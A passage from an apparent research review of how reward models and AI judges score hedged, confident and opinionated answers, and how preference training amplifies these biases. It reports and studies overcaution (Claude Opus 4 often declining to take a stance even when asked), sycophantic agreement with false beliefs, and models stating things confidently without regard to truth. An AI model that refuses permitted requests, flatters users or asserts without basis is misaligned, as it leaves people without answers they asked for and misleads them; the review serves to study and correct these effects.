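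There is better evidence that reward models keep other preferences from their earlier training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and the Llama-based models to words about individual goals, such as "success". The probabilities that Gemma and Llama gave these words before any preference training differed in the same way.

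They then trained new reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical labels and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Mostly overcoming it took roughly 100,000 labelled pairs or more, and even then a similar gap remained between these models and ones built on Alibaba's Qwen.

Christian and colleagues didn't test hedging, and a one-word answer is too short to include it. But their results mean a developer can't assume that raters are the cause when a reward model gives "it depends" a lower score. To find out, the developer could use the same labels to train reward models from several base models and see whether the penalty changes.

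### Plain wording did best with early AI judges

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested AI judges with a benchmark called EMBER. They added strengtheners such as "very confidently" or hedges such as "I'm not sure" to answers, using the 20 most common phrases of each kind in language model output. The judges were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.

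The first of EMBER's two tasks has 2,000 items. For each, the judge is given a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decides whether the model's answer is correct. It can do this by comparing the two answers, without considering tone. But GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were worded plainly, 91.2% when they contained a strengthener and only 73.7% when they contained a hedge. The smaller Llama model's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% for plain answers to 47.8% for hedged ones. GPT-4-turbo was the exception, accepting a slightly higher share of hedged answers than plain ones.

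In each of the second task's 823 items, the judge chooses between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct response when the incorrect one used plain wording.

| Judge | Correct response is plain | Correct response has a strengthener | Correct response has a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 67.4% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 83.3% | 72.0% |
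| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 89.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.9% | 88.3% |

Every judge did best with plain wording and worst with hedges. The stronger judges changed their choices less. These judges didn't reward confident language as such, since "definitely" also counted against an answer. But some of the strengthened answers were clumsy, such as "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", and a judge could reasonably object to the style.

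Lee and colleagues also had nine people judge 100 items from the first task, three for each kind of wording. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain wording, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with hedges. The test was small, and these people also had the reference answers, so it shows that people can ignore a hedge when they know the right answer, but not that raters will ignore one without that knowledge.

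The penalty for hedging was large enough to reverse a comparison between two models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

### Newer judges and less factual tasks

Later studies have used newer judges and tasks that depend less on a single right answer. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues had seven language models mark answers to job interview questions on a five-point scale. Each answer came in a confident version and a version with the same content plus phrases such as "I think", "perhaps" and "sort of". The confident versions averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610, and all seven models marked hedged answers lower.

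Many interview questions have no single correct answer, so judging interview answers is closer to judging questions of taste than EMBER is. But an interviewer is assessing the speaker, and a candidate who sounds unsure about their own work may be less capable. Someone who hedges about the film *Vertigo* may just have mixed feelings.

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half of which had been accepted, in both a more confident and a less confident style. Six AI reviewers then rated the papers from 1 to 10. The paper reports that the reviewers strongly and consistently preferred the confident versions.

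This may mostly be a penalty for expressing doubt, as it seemed to be with Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. The less confident versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, up from 1.5 in the original papers. The confident versions differed less from the originals, with strengtheners rising from 1.9 to 3.2 per thousand words. The rewriting may also have changed some of the claims. On an automatic test of factual consistency with the original, where 1 is perfect, the less confident versions scored 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965. Deleting the hedges raised the lower score to 0.935, so they accounted for part of the difference.

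The judge's prompt can also change how much assertiveness affects its verdicts. In experiments reported in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer more assertive had almost no effect under one prompting method and a clear effect under another.

AI judges also differ in which qualities they reward. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and explicit uncertainty. When two judges disagreed about which answer was better, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which answer had more of a given attribute. For example, 19 judges split 8–11 over two home workout plans, though all 19 rated the same plan as more specific. The researchers then estimated how much weight each judge gave each attribute, and these weights varied considerably between judges.

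Two judges could therefore agree that "it depends" is the more cautious answer to the hot dog question but disagree about whether caution is good. A developer can change the weights without retraining the judge. When Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to the labels in each dataset, the judges' average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. But this method copies the labels' standard, so it would remove a penalty for hedging only if the labels didn't penalize hedging.

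### Which opinions score higher

A scorer may also favour one side of a contested question. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, gave three open reward models 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, and the researchers had told GPT-3.5 Turbo to make them similar in style and length. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The preference was especially strong on climate and energy, but on taxes the right-leaning statements scored higher.

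The researchers also trained 12 reward models on sets of true and false statements, after removing the few about politics. Eleven also favoured the left-leaning statements. Like the results from Christian and colleagues, this suggests that a reward model can favour one side even if no rater expressed a political preference.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven reward models with the answers that Americans in 60 demographic groups gave to 493 survey questions. The models best matched people from the South and people with less education, and matched groups with more extreme political views relatively poorly, a pattern that is hard to describe as left-leaning.

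The two studies may have reached different results because they measured different things. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared them with the share of a group that gave each answer. On this measure, a reward model that gives every answer a similar score will look most like a group whose members disagree, whichever side it slightly favours. Most of the reward models in both studies date from around 2023, so current ones may lean differently.

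AI judges may also disagree with people about where the middle is. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges placed sample answers on a scale where positive numbers are left-wing. On average, they gave a left-leaning answer 50.1, a right-leaning one −62.3 and a balanced one 15.5. There was only one balanced answer, and it may actually have leaned slightly left. If the judges were wrong about it, a developer who told them to reward neutrality could end up rewarding slightly off-centre answers.

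### From facts to films

Most of the tests of hedging used questions with right answers. The ideal ordering that Fein and colleagues proposed depends on the question having a right answer, so it can't show that a reward model is wrong to score "*Vertigo* is better" above "I'm not sure, but perhaps *Vertigo*". Neither version is ideal under OpenAI's rule that an opinion should sound subjective rather than uncertain.

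The factual tests still help predict how reward models will score hedged opinions. If a hedge shifts the hidden state in roughly the same direction on most subjects, a reward model that penalises it in trivia answers will probably penalise it in answers about films. The correction's effect on ordinary chat answers gives this some support. The five models in the table would probably not give a high score to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think *Vertigo* is better".

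How scorers treat balanced answers and refusals to take sides, which may not express any doubt, is much harder to predict. The factual tests also don't show whether a flat assertion scores higher than an opinion presented as the writer's own. EMBER suggests that "*Vertigo* is definitely better" might score below "*Vertigo* is better", but both are flat assertions. Fulay's pairs had two opinions in a similar style, so they measure which side a reward model favours, not whether it favours taking a side. None of these studies gave a reward model or an AI judge the same opinion in several forms, and there may be no published test that does.

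### A test with matched answers

To fill this gap, a researcher could write six answers to the same question, such as whether school vouchers are good policy. One would state as fact that they are good policy, and another that they are bad policy. Two more would give the same verdicts as the speaker's own opinion. The fifth would be balanced, and the sixth would decline to take a side. The reasons for each verdict would be the same whether it was stated as fact or as opinion, and all six answers would be about the same length.

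Writing answers for both sides is essential because the scorer may favour one. The table gives invented scores for a reward model that favours vouchers.

| Form | For vouchers | Against vouchers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Owned opinion | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Balanced answer | – | – | 1.9 |
| Declined opinion | – | – | 0.2 |

Averaging the scores for answers on both sides cancels the model's lean towards vouchers and shows that it scores balanced answers slightly above both flat assertions and opinions marked as the speaker's own. A researcher who tested only answers in favour of vouchers would see the flat assertion beat the balanced answer, 2.0 to 1.9, and might conclude that the model rewards assertion. Among answers against vouchers, the flat assertion loses by 0.9. Marking an opinion as the speaker's own adds 0.3 on both sides, which corresponds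 to a 57% win rate over the flat assertion under the Bradley–Terry formula. If it added 0.3 only to the answer against vouchers, the model would be penalising flat assertions only on the side it scores lower.

The researcher should test hedging separately by adding the same expression of doubt to the flat and owned versions. The owned versions also need a less ambiguous phrase than "I think", such as "My own view is". The five-point hedging scale in *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts opposing arguments as well as statements of uncertainty, so a confident, balanced answer would probably score high. Graders could avoid this by rating separately whether an answer takes a side, how firmly it does so and whether it presents the other side.

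The matching can't be perfect, because a balanced answer has to split its space between two sets of reasons, and an answer that declines can explain why but can't argue for either side. The cleanest comparison is therefore between flat assertions and opinions stated as the writer's own. Using many questions, each with several wordings, would reduce the chance that one odd phrase decides the result. AI judges should see every pair in both orders, because some favour whichever answer comes first.

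The questions should include matters of taste, contested issues and facts. If a reward model penalises hedging equally on all three, it has probably learned a general rule about wording. If the penalty is much smaller on matters of taste, tests that use factual questions have overstated the problem for subjective ones. Some prompts should also include the user's own opinion, to check whether a flat assertion scores higher only when the user already agrees with it. Having human raters state their views and then score the same answers would show whether reward models and AI judges reflect human preferences or exaggerate them.

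## What training on these labels does to models, and how it can be corrected

Training a language model on scores from a reward model or an AI judge can turn a mild preference among raters into something the model does almost every time.

### From 62% to 99%

In the Chatbot Arena votes, the more confident answer won about 62% of the pairs that differed in confidence. If a reward model learns exactly this preference, then by the Bradley–Terry formula it scores a confident answer ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49, higher than a hedged one.

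In the ideal solution that Rafailov and colleagues derived, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly drift from the earlier model is penalized. If assertive answers score 0.49 higher than hedged ones, their odds are multiplied by exp(0.49/β), which is about 134 when β is 0.1. A model that used to give both kinds equally often would then give assertive answers more than 99% of the time.

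The table shows the share of assertive answers after training, always starting from an even split.

| Assertive answer's win rate among raters | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 62% | 62% | 73% | 99% |

With β at 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. With β at 0.1, the raters' 62% preference would raise even a 5% rate of assertive answers to 88%.

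The calculation assumes, for simplicity, that the reward model has learned the raters' preference accurately, that assertive and hedged answers are otherwise alike, and that training reaches the ideal solution. Developers also rescale scores, so a β of 0.1 can mean strong pressure in one system and weak pressure in another.

The second assumption matters most, because *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that average scores alone don't decide the outcome. A trait becomes more common exactly when answers that have it average a higher exp(r/β) than answers that lack it, and this average depends heavily on the highest-scoring answers. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to assert or hedge. Every assertive answer scores 0.49, while 99% of hedged answers score 0 and the other 1% score 1.49. With β at 1, training makes the model assertive 61% of the time. With β at 0.1, the few high-scoring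 hedged answers raise the hedged average so much that the model hedges more than 99% of the time.

The paper also tested whether optimisation makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more common. It used many factual prompts in which a user stated a false belief, and for each prompt it compared the scores of 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When a program kept only the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement became more common on those prompts as the number of answers grew, and less common on the rest.

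### Overconfidence after preference training

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) looked for similar effects in models' stated confidence. Models answered multiple-choice questions and then rated their own confidence from 0 to 10. Two models with only supervised fine-tuning used much of the scale, while their counterparts trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave high ratings.

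To find the cause, the researchers attached random confidence ratings to answers from a benchmark for reward models. The reward models consistently gave the same answer a higher score when its confidence rating was 7 to 10 than when it was 0 to 3, even if the answer was labeled the worse of a pair in the benchmark.

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training so that it prefers high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores:

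adjusted score = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the answer's score with the confidence rating removed, the average is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8, and one that scores one point below loses 0.8.

The researchers measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by confidence. On common-sense questions, the error for Llama 3 8B was 0.21 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.17 after ordinary PPO, 0.12 with PPO-M and 0.05 with PPO-C.

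Ordinary PPO therefore reduced the error in this case. It lowered the error in nine of Leng and colleagues' twelve comparisons for Llama, although they describe it as harming calibration. The error probably fell in part because the model became more accurate. On school maths problems that it solved step by step, accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. But the error rose in nine of the twelve comparisons when some training prompts included a request for a confidence rating and the uncorrected reward model scored the replies. The harm seems to come mainly from using a biased reward model to score replies that state a confidence.

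Both corrections use the raters' approval as a stand-in for quality, so neither needs an answer key and both can be applied to questions of taste. On a question about *Vertigo* and *Citizen Kane*, though, they would train a model to state popular opinions confidently and unpopular ones timidly.

### How stances change during training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied opinions more directly in *Value Drifts*. They asked small Llama and Qwen models 550 questions from PRISM at many points during training. The questions covered 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as for, against or neutral on the topic.

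Supervised fine-tuning had large effects early in training. One Llama model gave neutral answers on immigration much more often (up 38 percentage points) after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, gave supportive answers more often instead (up 15 points). Neither dataset was meant to teach political views, but about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

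The researchers conclude that later preference training changed models' stances little, but their figures for UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with AI-generated labels, suggest a larger change. The table shows how the share of neutral answers changed under PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its earlier version.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
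| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Neutral answers became less common in all nine cases. PPO and SimPO mostly replaced them with supportive answers, while DPO mostly replaced them with opposing ones on immigration and climate change. The methods used the same labels, so the models don't seem to have learned a particular opinion from them, but they may have learned to take a side more often. This is some of the most direct evidence that preference training can make models more opinionated, but it comes from small models and one dataset. On a different dataset, HH-RLHF, the researchers report that stances on abortion stayed stable.

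Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to a lack of contrast between chosen and rejected answers, which usually took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. To test this, they generated a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts and always labelled the same side as chosen. When that was the supporting side, DPO raised Llama's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, but PPO didn't change it.

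If one side always wins, the ideal solution is for the model to take that side every time, but none of the three methods achieved this. Real training can therefore fall far short of the 99% in the earlier calculation, and the choice of algorithm can matter as much as the labels. β also doesn't always have the effect the formula predicts. A larger β kept PPO closer to the earlier model, as expected, but Bhatia and colleagues report that it let DPO move further away. One possible reason is that a larger β also makes DPO's individual training steps bigger, which matters if training stops early.

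### Stances and yielding before preference training

Some of what people blame on preference labels is present before a model is trained on them. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the political stances of models with those in their training documents. OLMo 3, whose training data are public, leaned the same way on policy issues at every training stage, and only the strength of its stances changed. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.7 to 1 in its pretraining data, 6.3 to 1 in its fine-tuning data and 4.5 to 1 in its preference data. Models' stances correlated strongly with those in their training data, but the comparison covers only eight policy areas and can't show that the documents caused the models' stances.

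Models also start yielding to users before post-training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories. They gave each model a short moral story and a verdict it had supposedly reached, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. The OLMo 3 7B base model reversed the verdict 54 percentage points more often after disagreement than after a neutral remark. Much of this yielding appeared when the developers added instruction-like text to the later part of pretraining. Across the training histories, the training between the base model and the released one changed this gap by a median of 11 points, in either direction.

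Preference training had a clearer effect on which stories made a model yield. For Tülu 3 8B, the version saved after preference training predicted this pattern in the released model far better than a different model trained from the same base did. A developer who measures only the average could therefore miss a change in which stories make the model yield.

### Why deployed models still balance and decline

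Many deployed models are more reserved than we would expect if raters reward confidence and training amplifies it. In *MillStone* (2025), Claude Opus 4 frequently refused to take a stance even when the prompt explicitly asked for one, especially on controversial political issues, though the other models rarely refused. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) let 20 models choose which questions to answer, and all 20 strongly avoided ethical judgements and requests for product recommendations.

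Hedging is also easy to reduce by prompting. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026) put 50 subjective questions, such as whether remote work is better than office work, to three small commercial models. Their answers averaged 1.59 for hedging on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.07 for factual questions. Asking for a straight answer with "no maybes, no qualifiers" reduced the subjective average to 0.43. An AI judge scored the answers, and a human checker gave exactly the same score only 67% of the time, but the drop is too large to be explained by that disagreement. These models had learned to hedge by default but could still answer directly.

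The labels may explain part of this reserve, since PRISM's raters marked down definitive opinions on controversial topics, but supervised fine-tuning may explain more. A team at Google DeepMind applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that they behaved much like the released models on a range of safety tests. None of these tests measured opinions, and the team warns against applying the result to other companies' models. But along with the effect of WildChat, the result suggests that a developer can set much of a model's default behaviour by choosing the example answers.

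Companies can also build their behaviour rules directly into the reward. If a developer subtracts a penalty, c, from the score of every flat assertion on a contested question, the odds of an assertion change by a factor of exp((0.49 − c)/β). A penalty of 0.49 exactly cancels the raters' preference, so a rule needs little weight to offset the labels.

The penalty needs the right weight. With β at 0.1 and a model that starts out assertive half the time, a penalty of 0.39 leaves the model 73% assertive and a penalty of 0.59 leaves it 27% assertive. A penalty of 1 would make it assertive less than 1% of the time. Under strong optimisation, the same labels with slightly different penalties could therefore produce a model that almost always gives opinions or one that almost never does.

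*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a penalty of this kind for agreement with false beliefs, and proves that it is the smallest change that keeps training from making such agreement more common. The paper doesn't test the penalty in practice. To use it, a developer would need a program that reliably detects agreement, which is hard when an answer only implies agreement. The penalty also preserves the earlier model's behaviour, so it would help with hedging only if the earlier model hedged about the right amount.

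Nobody outside the companies can say how much each of these influences contributes. The clearest test would be to train the same model twice on identical preference labels, once with the behaviour rules and once without, and compare the two versions' answers to contested questions.

### Does this training make models indifferent to truth?

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that preference training can make models indifferent to truth, and that this is worse than making them overconfident. The argument uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced without caring whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't. DeVilling claims that preference training rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which shows whether an answer is true, so the resulting model can disregard truth without intending to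 deceive.

The reward seems to track truth, but only as far as raters can detect mistakes. OpenAI and NVIDIA told their raters to consider whether answers were true, and truthfulness was one of the traits that predicted raters' choices in HH-RLHF, so it is too strong to say that the reward is unrelated to truth. But Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers, so the reward may depend little on truth when a confident tone discourages checking.

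DeVilling's distinction between calibration and humility is more convincing. A model could be 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and get 35 right, but word every one as "The answer is X". Its internal estimates would be perfectly calibrated, but readers couldn't tell that any particular answer was doubtful. DeVilling therefore proposes comparing the confidence of an answer's wording with the strength of the evidence behind it, but admits that measuring the evidence is an unsolved problem.

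Questions of taste may have no true answer, but a model could still write about them without regard to whether it has any basis for what it writes. It does this when it calls lobster rolls delicious because such sentences score well, or when it invents a reason for preferring *Vertigo*. DeVilling's test could still apply to that reason.

The paper's proposed remedy of rewarding "I don't know" is less suited to questions of taste. A model that has read widely about two films and writes "I don't know which is better" may not lack any fact that would settle the matter. The paper also presents no new data, and its premise that raters favour assertion is only partly right, given how PRISM's raters treated definitive opinions.

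### Rewards that need a right answer

For factual questions, developers now have better ways to reward honest confidence than the corrections Leng and colleagues proposed. Training on quizzes and maths usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain, since a wrong guess isn't penalised. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead has the model state its confidence along with its answer, and rewards both.

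The confidence part relies on a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that pays best, on average, when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a simple version:

reward = c − (p − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the stated confidence. If a model is right 70% of the time, its average reward is 0.49 when it always states 70% confidence, 0.40 when it always states 100% and 0.45 when it always states 50%. The ordinary reward would average 0.70 in every case, so it would not encourage the model to state its confidence accurately.

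Another version, *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), uses a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a squared-error rule during fine-tuning, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. All of these versions require knowing whether the answer was correct.

The claim "*Vertigo* is better" has no agreed value of c. A developer could set c to 1 whenever a rater prefers the answer, but p would then be a forecast of approval, and the model would learn to sound surest about the opinions that most raters share. Having the model openly forecast people's tastes would be more honest, and a scoring rule could reward accurate forecasts. These forecasts would improve recommendations, but they wouldn't help someone who wants to know which film is better and why.

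### Answer pairs that differ only in stance

Even when a question has no correct answer, developers can decide which behaviour to reward and adjust the training data or the reward model to match. They can reverse selected labels, as Movva and colleagues did with refusals, or subtract a hedging direction from a reward model's hidden states. They can also write pairs of answers that match in length, facts and reasons but differ in whether they take a side, or in which side they take, so that the label can't accidentally reward anything else.

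Bhatia and colleagues used DPO on synthetic pairs with this kind of contrast, and a few thousand prompts were enough to shift a small model's stances a long way. This makes a lopsided set of labels dangerous. A developer could label each side of an issue as the winner equally often, so that neither gains. But if every pair contains two one-sided answers, the model learns nothing about whether to take a side at all.

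Always choosing the neutral answer causes a different problem. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on requests for personal advice and on statements in which users described harmful things they had done or meant to do. After training, the model explicitly approved of or criticized the behavior in 0.6% of its replies to the harmful statements, down from 15.7%. But it often accepted the user's framing and comforted them. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, the model replied that the user's feelings were valid and didn't discuss the cheating. A reply can come across as approval even if it takes no position, so a label for neutrality needs to specify what the model should be neutral about.

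### Separate ratings for content and stance

A developer could also ask raters separately how accurate and well argued each answer is and whether they agree with it, then base the reward only on the first rating. Written criteria like those in CoVal could define what counts as well argued.

The fairness ratings in PARETO give some reason for optimism, but those in Rathje and colleagues' experiments don't. A rater who agrees with an answer may sincerely rate its arguments higher, so the answer's stance still affects the reward through the content score.

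Recording each rater's own position beforehand would let the developer give both sides equal weight, as maximum equal approval does, but it wouldn't separate the stance a response takes from how firmly it is stated. "School vouchers are good policy" and "there's something to be said for school vouchers" differ both in how sure they sound and in what they claim, so no pair of rating scales can fully separate the two.

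### Labels that keep disagreement

Majority voting makes amplification worse. If each rater has a 62% chance of preferring the assertive answer, that answer wins a majority of three raters 68% of the time and a majority of 101 raters about 99% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority labels would learn a gap much larger than the 0.49 that corresponds to a 62% preference. Training on every individual label avoids this.

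It doesn't stop the later amplification. The reward model still learns a gap of 0.49, and with β at 0.1 the ideal solution is still 99% assertive. Raising β to 1 would reproduce the raters' split, but β applies to every trait. If raters preferred correct answers to wrong ones 90% of the time, a model that started with an even split would still be wrong 10% of the time. Disagreement has to change the training target, not just be stored in the dataset.

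Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use simulated vetoes to rank replies about personal conflicts. For each conflict, a language model lists the people involved and keeps the three most relevant. The model in training writes several replies, and the first model predicts whether the user and each of those three people would accept or veto each reply. Any reply that everyone accepts ranks above one that somebody vetoes, so a majority can't overrule a minority.

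In personal disputes where Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, training reduced the share of replies that took that person's side from 75.0% to 34.1%. The trained model also took explicit positions more often than before, approving or criticising in 85.5% of its replies to harmful statements, so considering several viewpoints didn't make it evasive. But it was also more likely to criticise users who had done nothing wrong. Its vetoes came from simulated people, who may reflect a model's stereotypes, and the researchers used Reddit verdicts to judge success.

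Vetoes would be harder to use on contested questions. Simulated opponents of abortion would reject an answer that defended it, and supporters would reject one that condemned it, so the method would favour a balanced answer, which may be what the developer wants. But if one side also rejected any answer that presented the other's case, as some PARETO participants did, there would be no preferred answer to train on. On questions of taste, few answers would be vetoed, since hardly anyone besides the user has a stake in which film they watch.

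### Personalisation

For questions of taste, it seems natural to use a personalised reward model, which adjusts its scores to one person's past choices. Someone who always picks plain verdicts would get "*Vertigo*, for the second half", and someone who prefers comparisons would get a comparison. This works better than averaging the two camps of hot dog raters, because each camp gets the kind of answer it wants.

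On contested questions, the same method could turn a moderate preference for agreement into almost constant flattery. Suppose a supporter of school vouchers chooses the pro-voucher answer 70% of the time. The gap in scores between the two answers is then 0.85, and with β at 0.1, a model that started out giving each answer half the time would end up agreeing with the user more than 99.9% of the time. An evenly split pool of raters gives some protection because the two sides' choices cancel out, but personalisation removes it by including the user's side in the reward model's input.

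Pooled labels don't fully protect against flattery either, because prompts often reveal the user's side. A reward model can learn to favour whatever view the prompt expresses, even from an evenly split pool. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since they are rewarding agreement with themselves. The paper doesn't test this, but personalised labels would usually come from the people who wrote the prompts.

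A safer design would personalise the form of an answer but not its stance. A developer could learn a user's preferred answer length, or whether they want a recommendation before the reasons, while keeping their political and moral views out of the profile. The boundary isn't always clear, because a preference for directness can change what an answer claims. When *Demands Are All You Need* asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for a straight answer on whether it is ethical to eat meat, the model answered "No" and then added that leaving out the qualifiers had been misleading. A stored preference for directness could have the same effect on the answer to every moral question the user asks, so it would be better to apply it only to questions of taste and practical advice.
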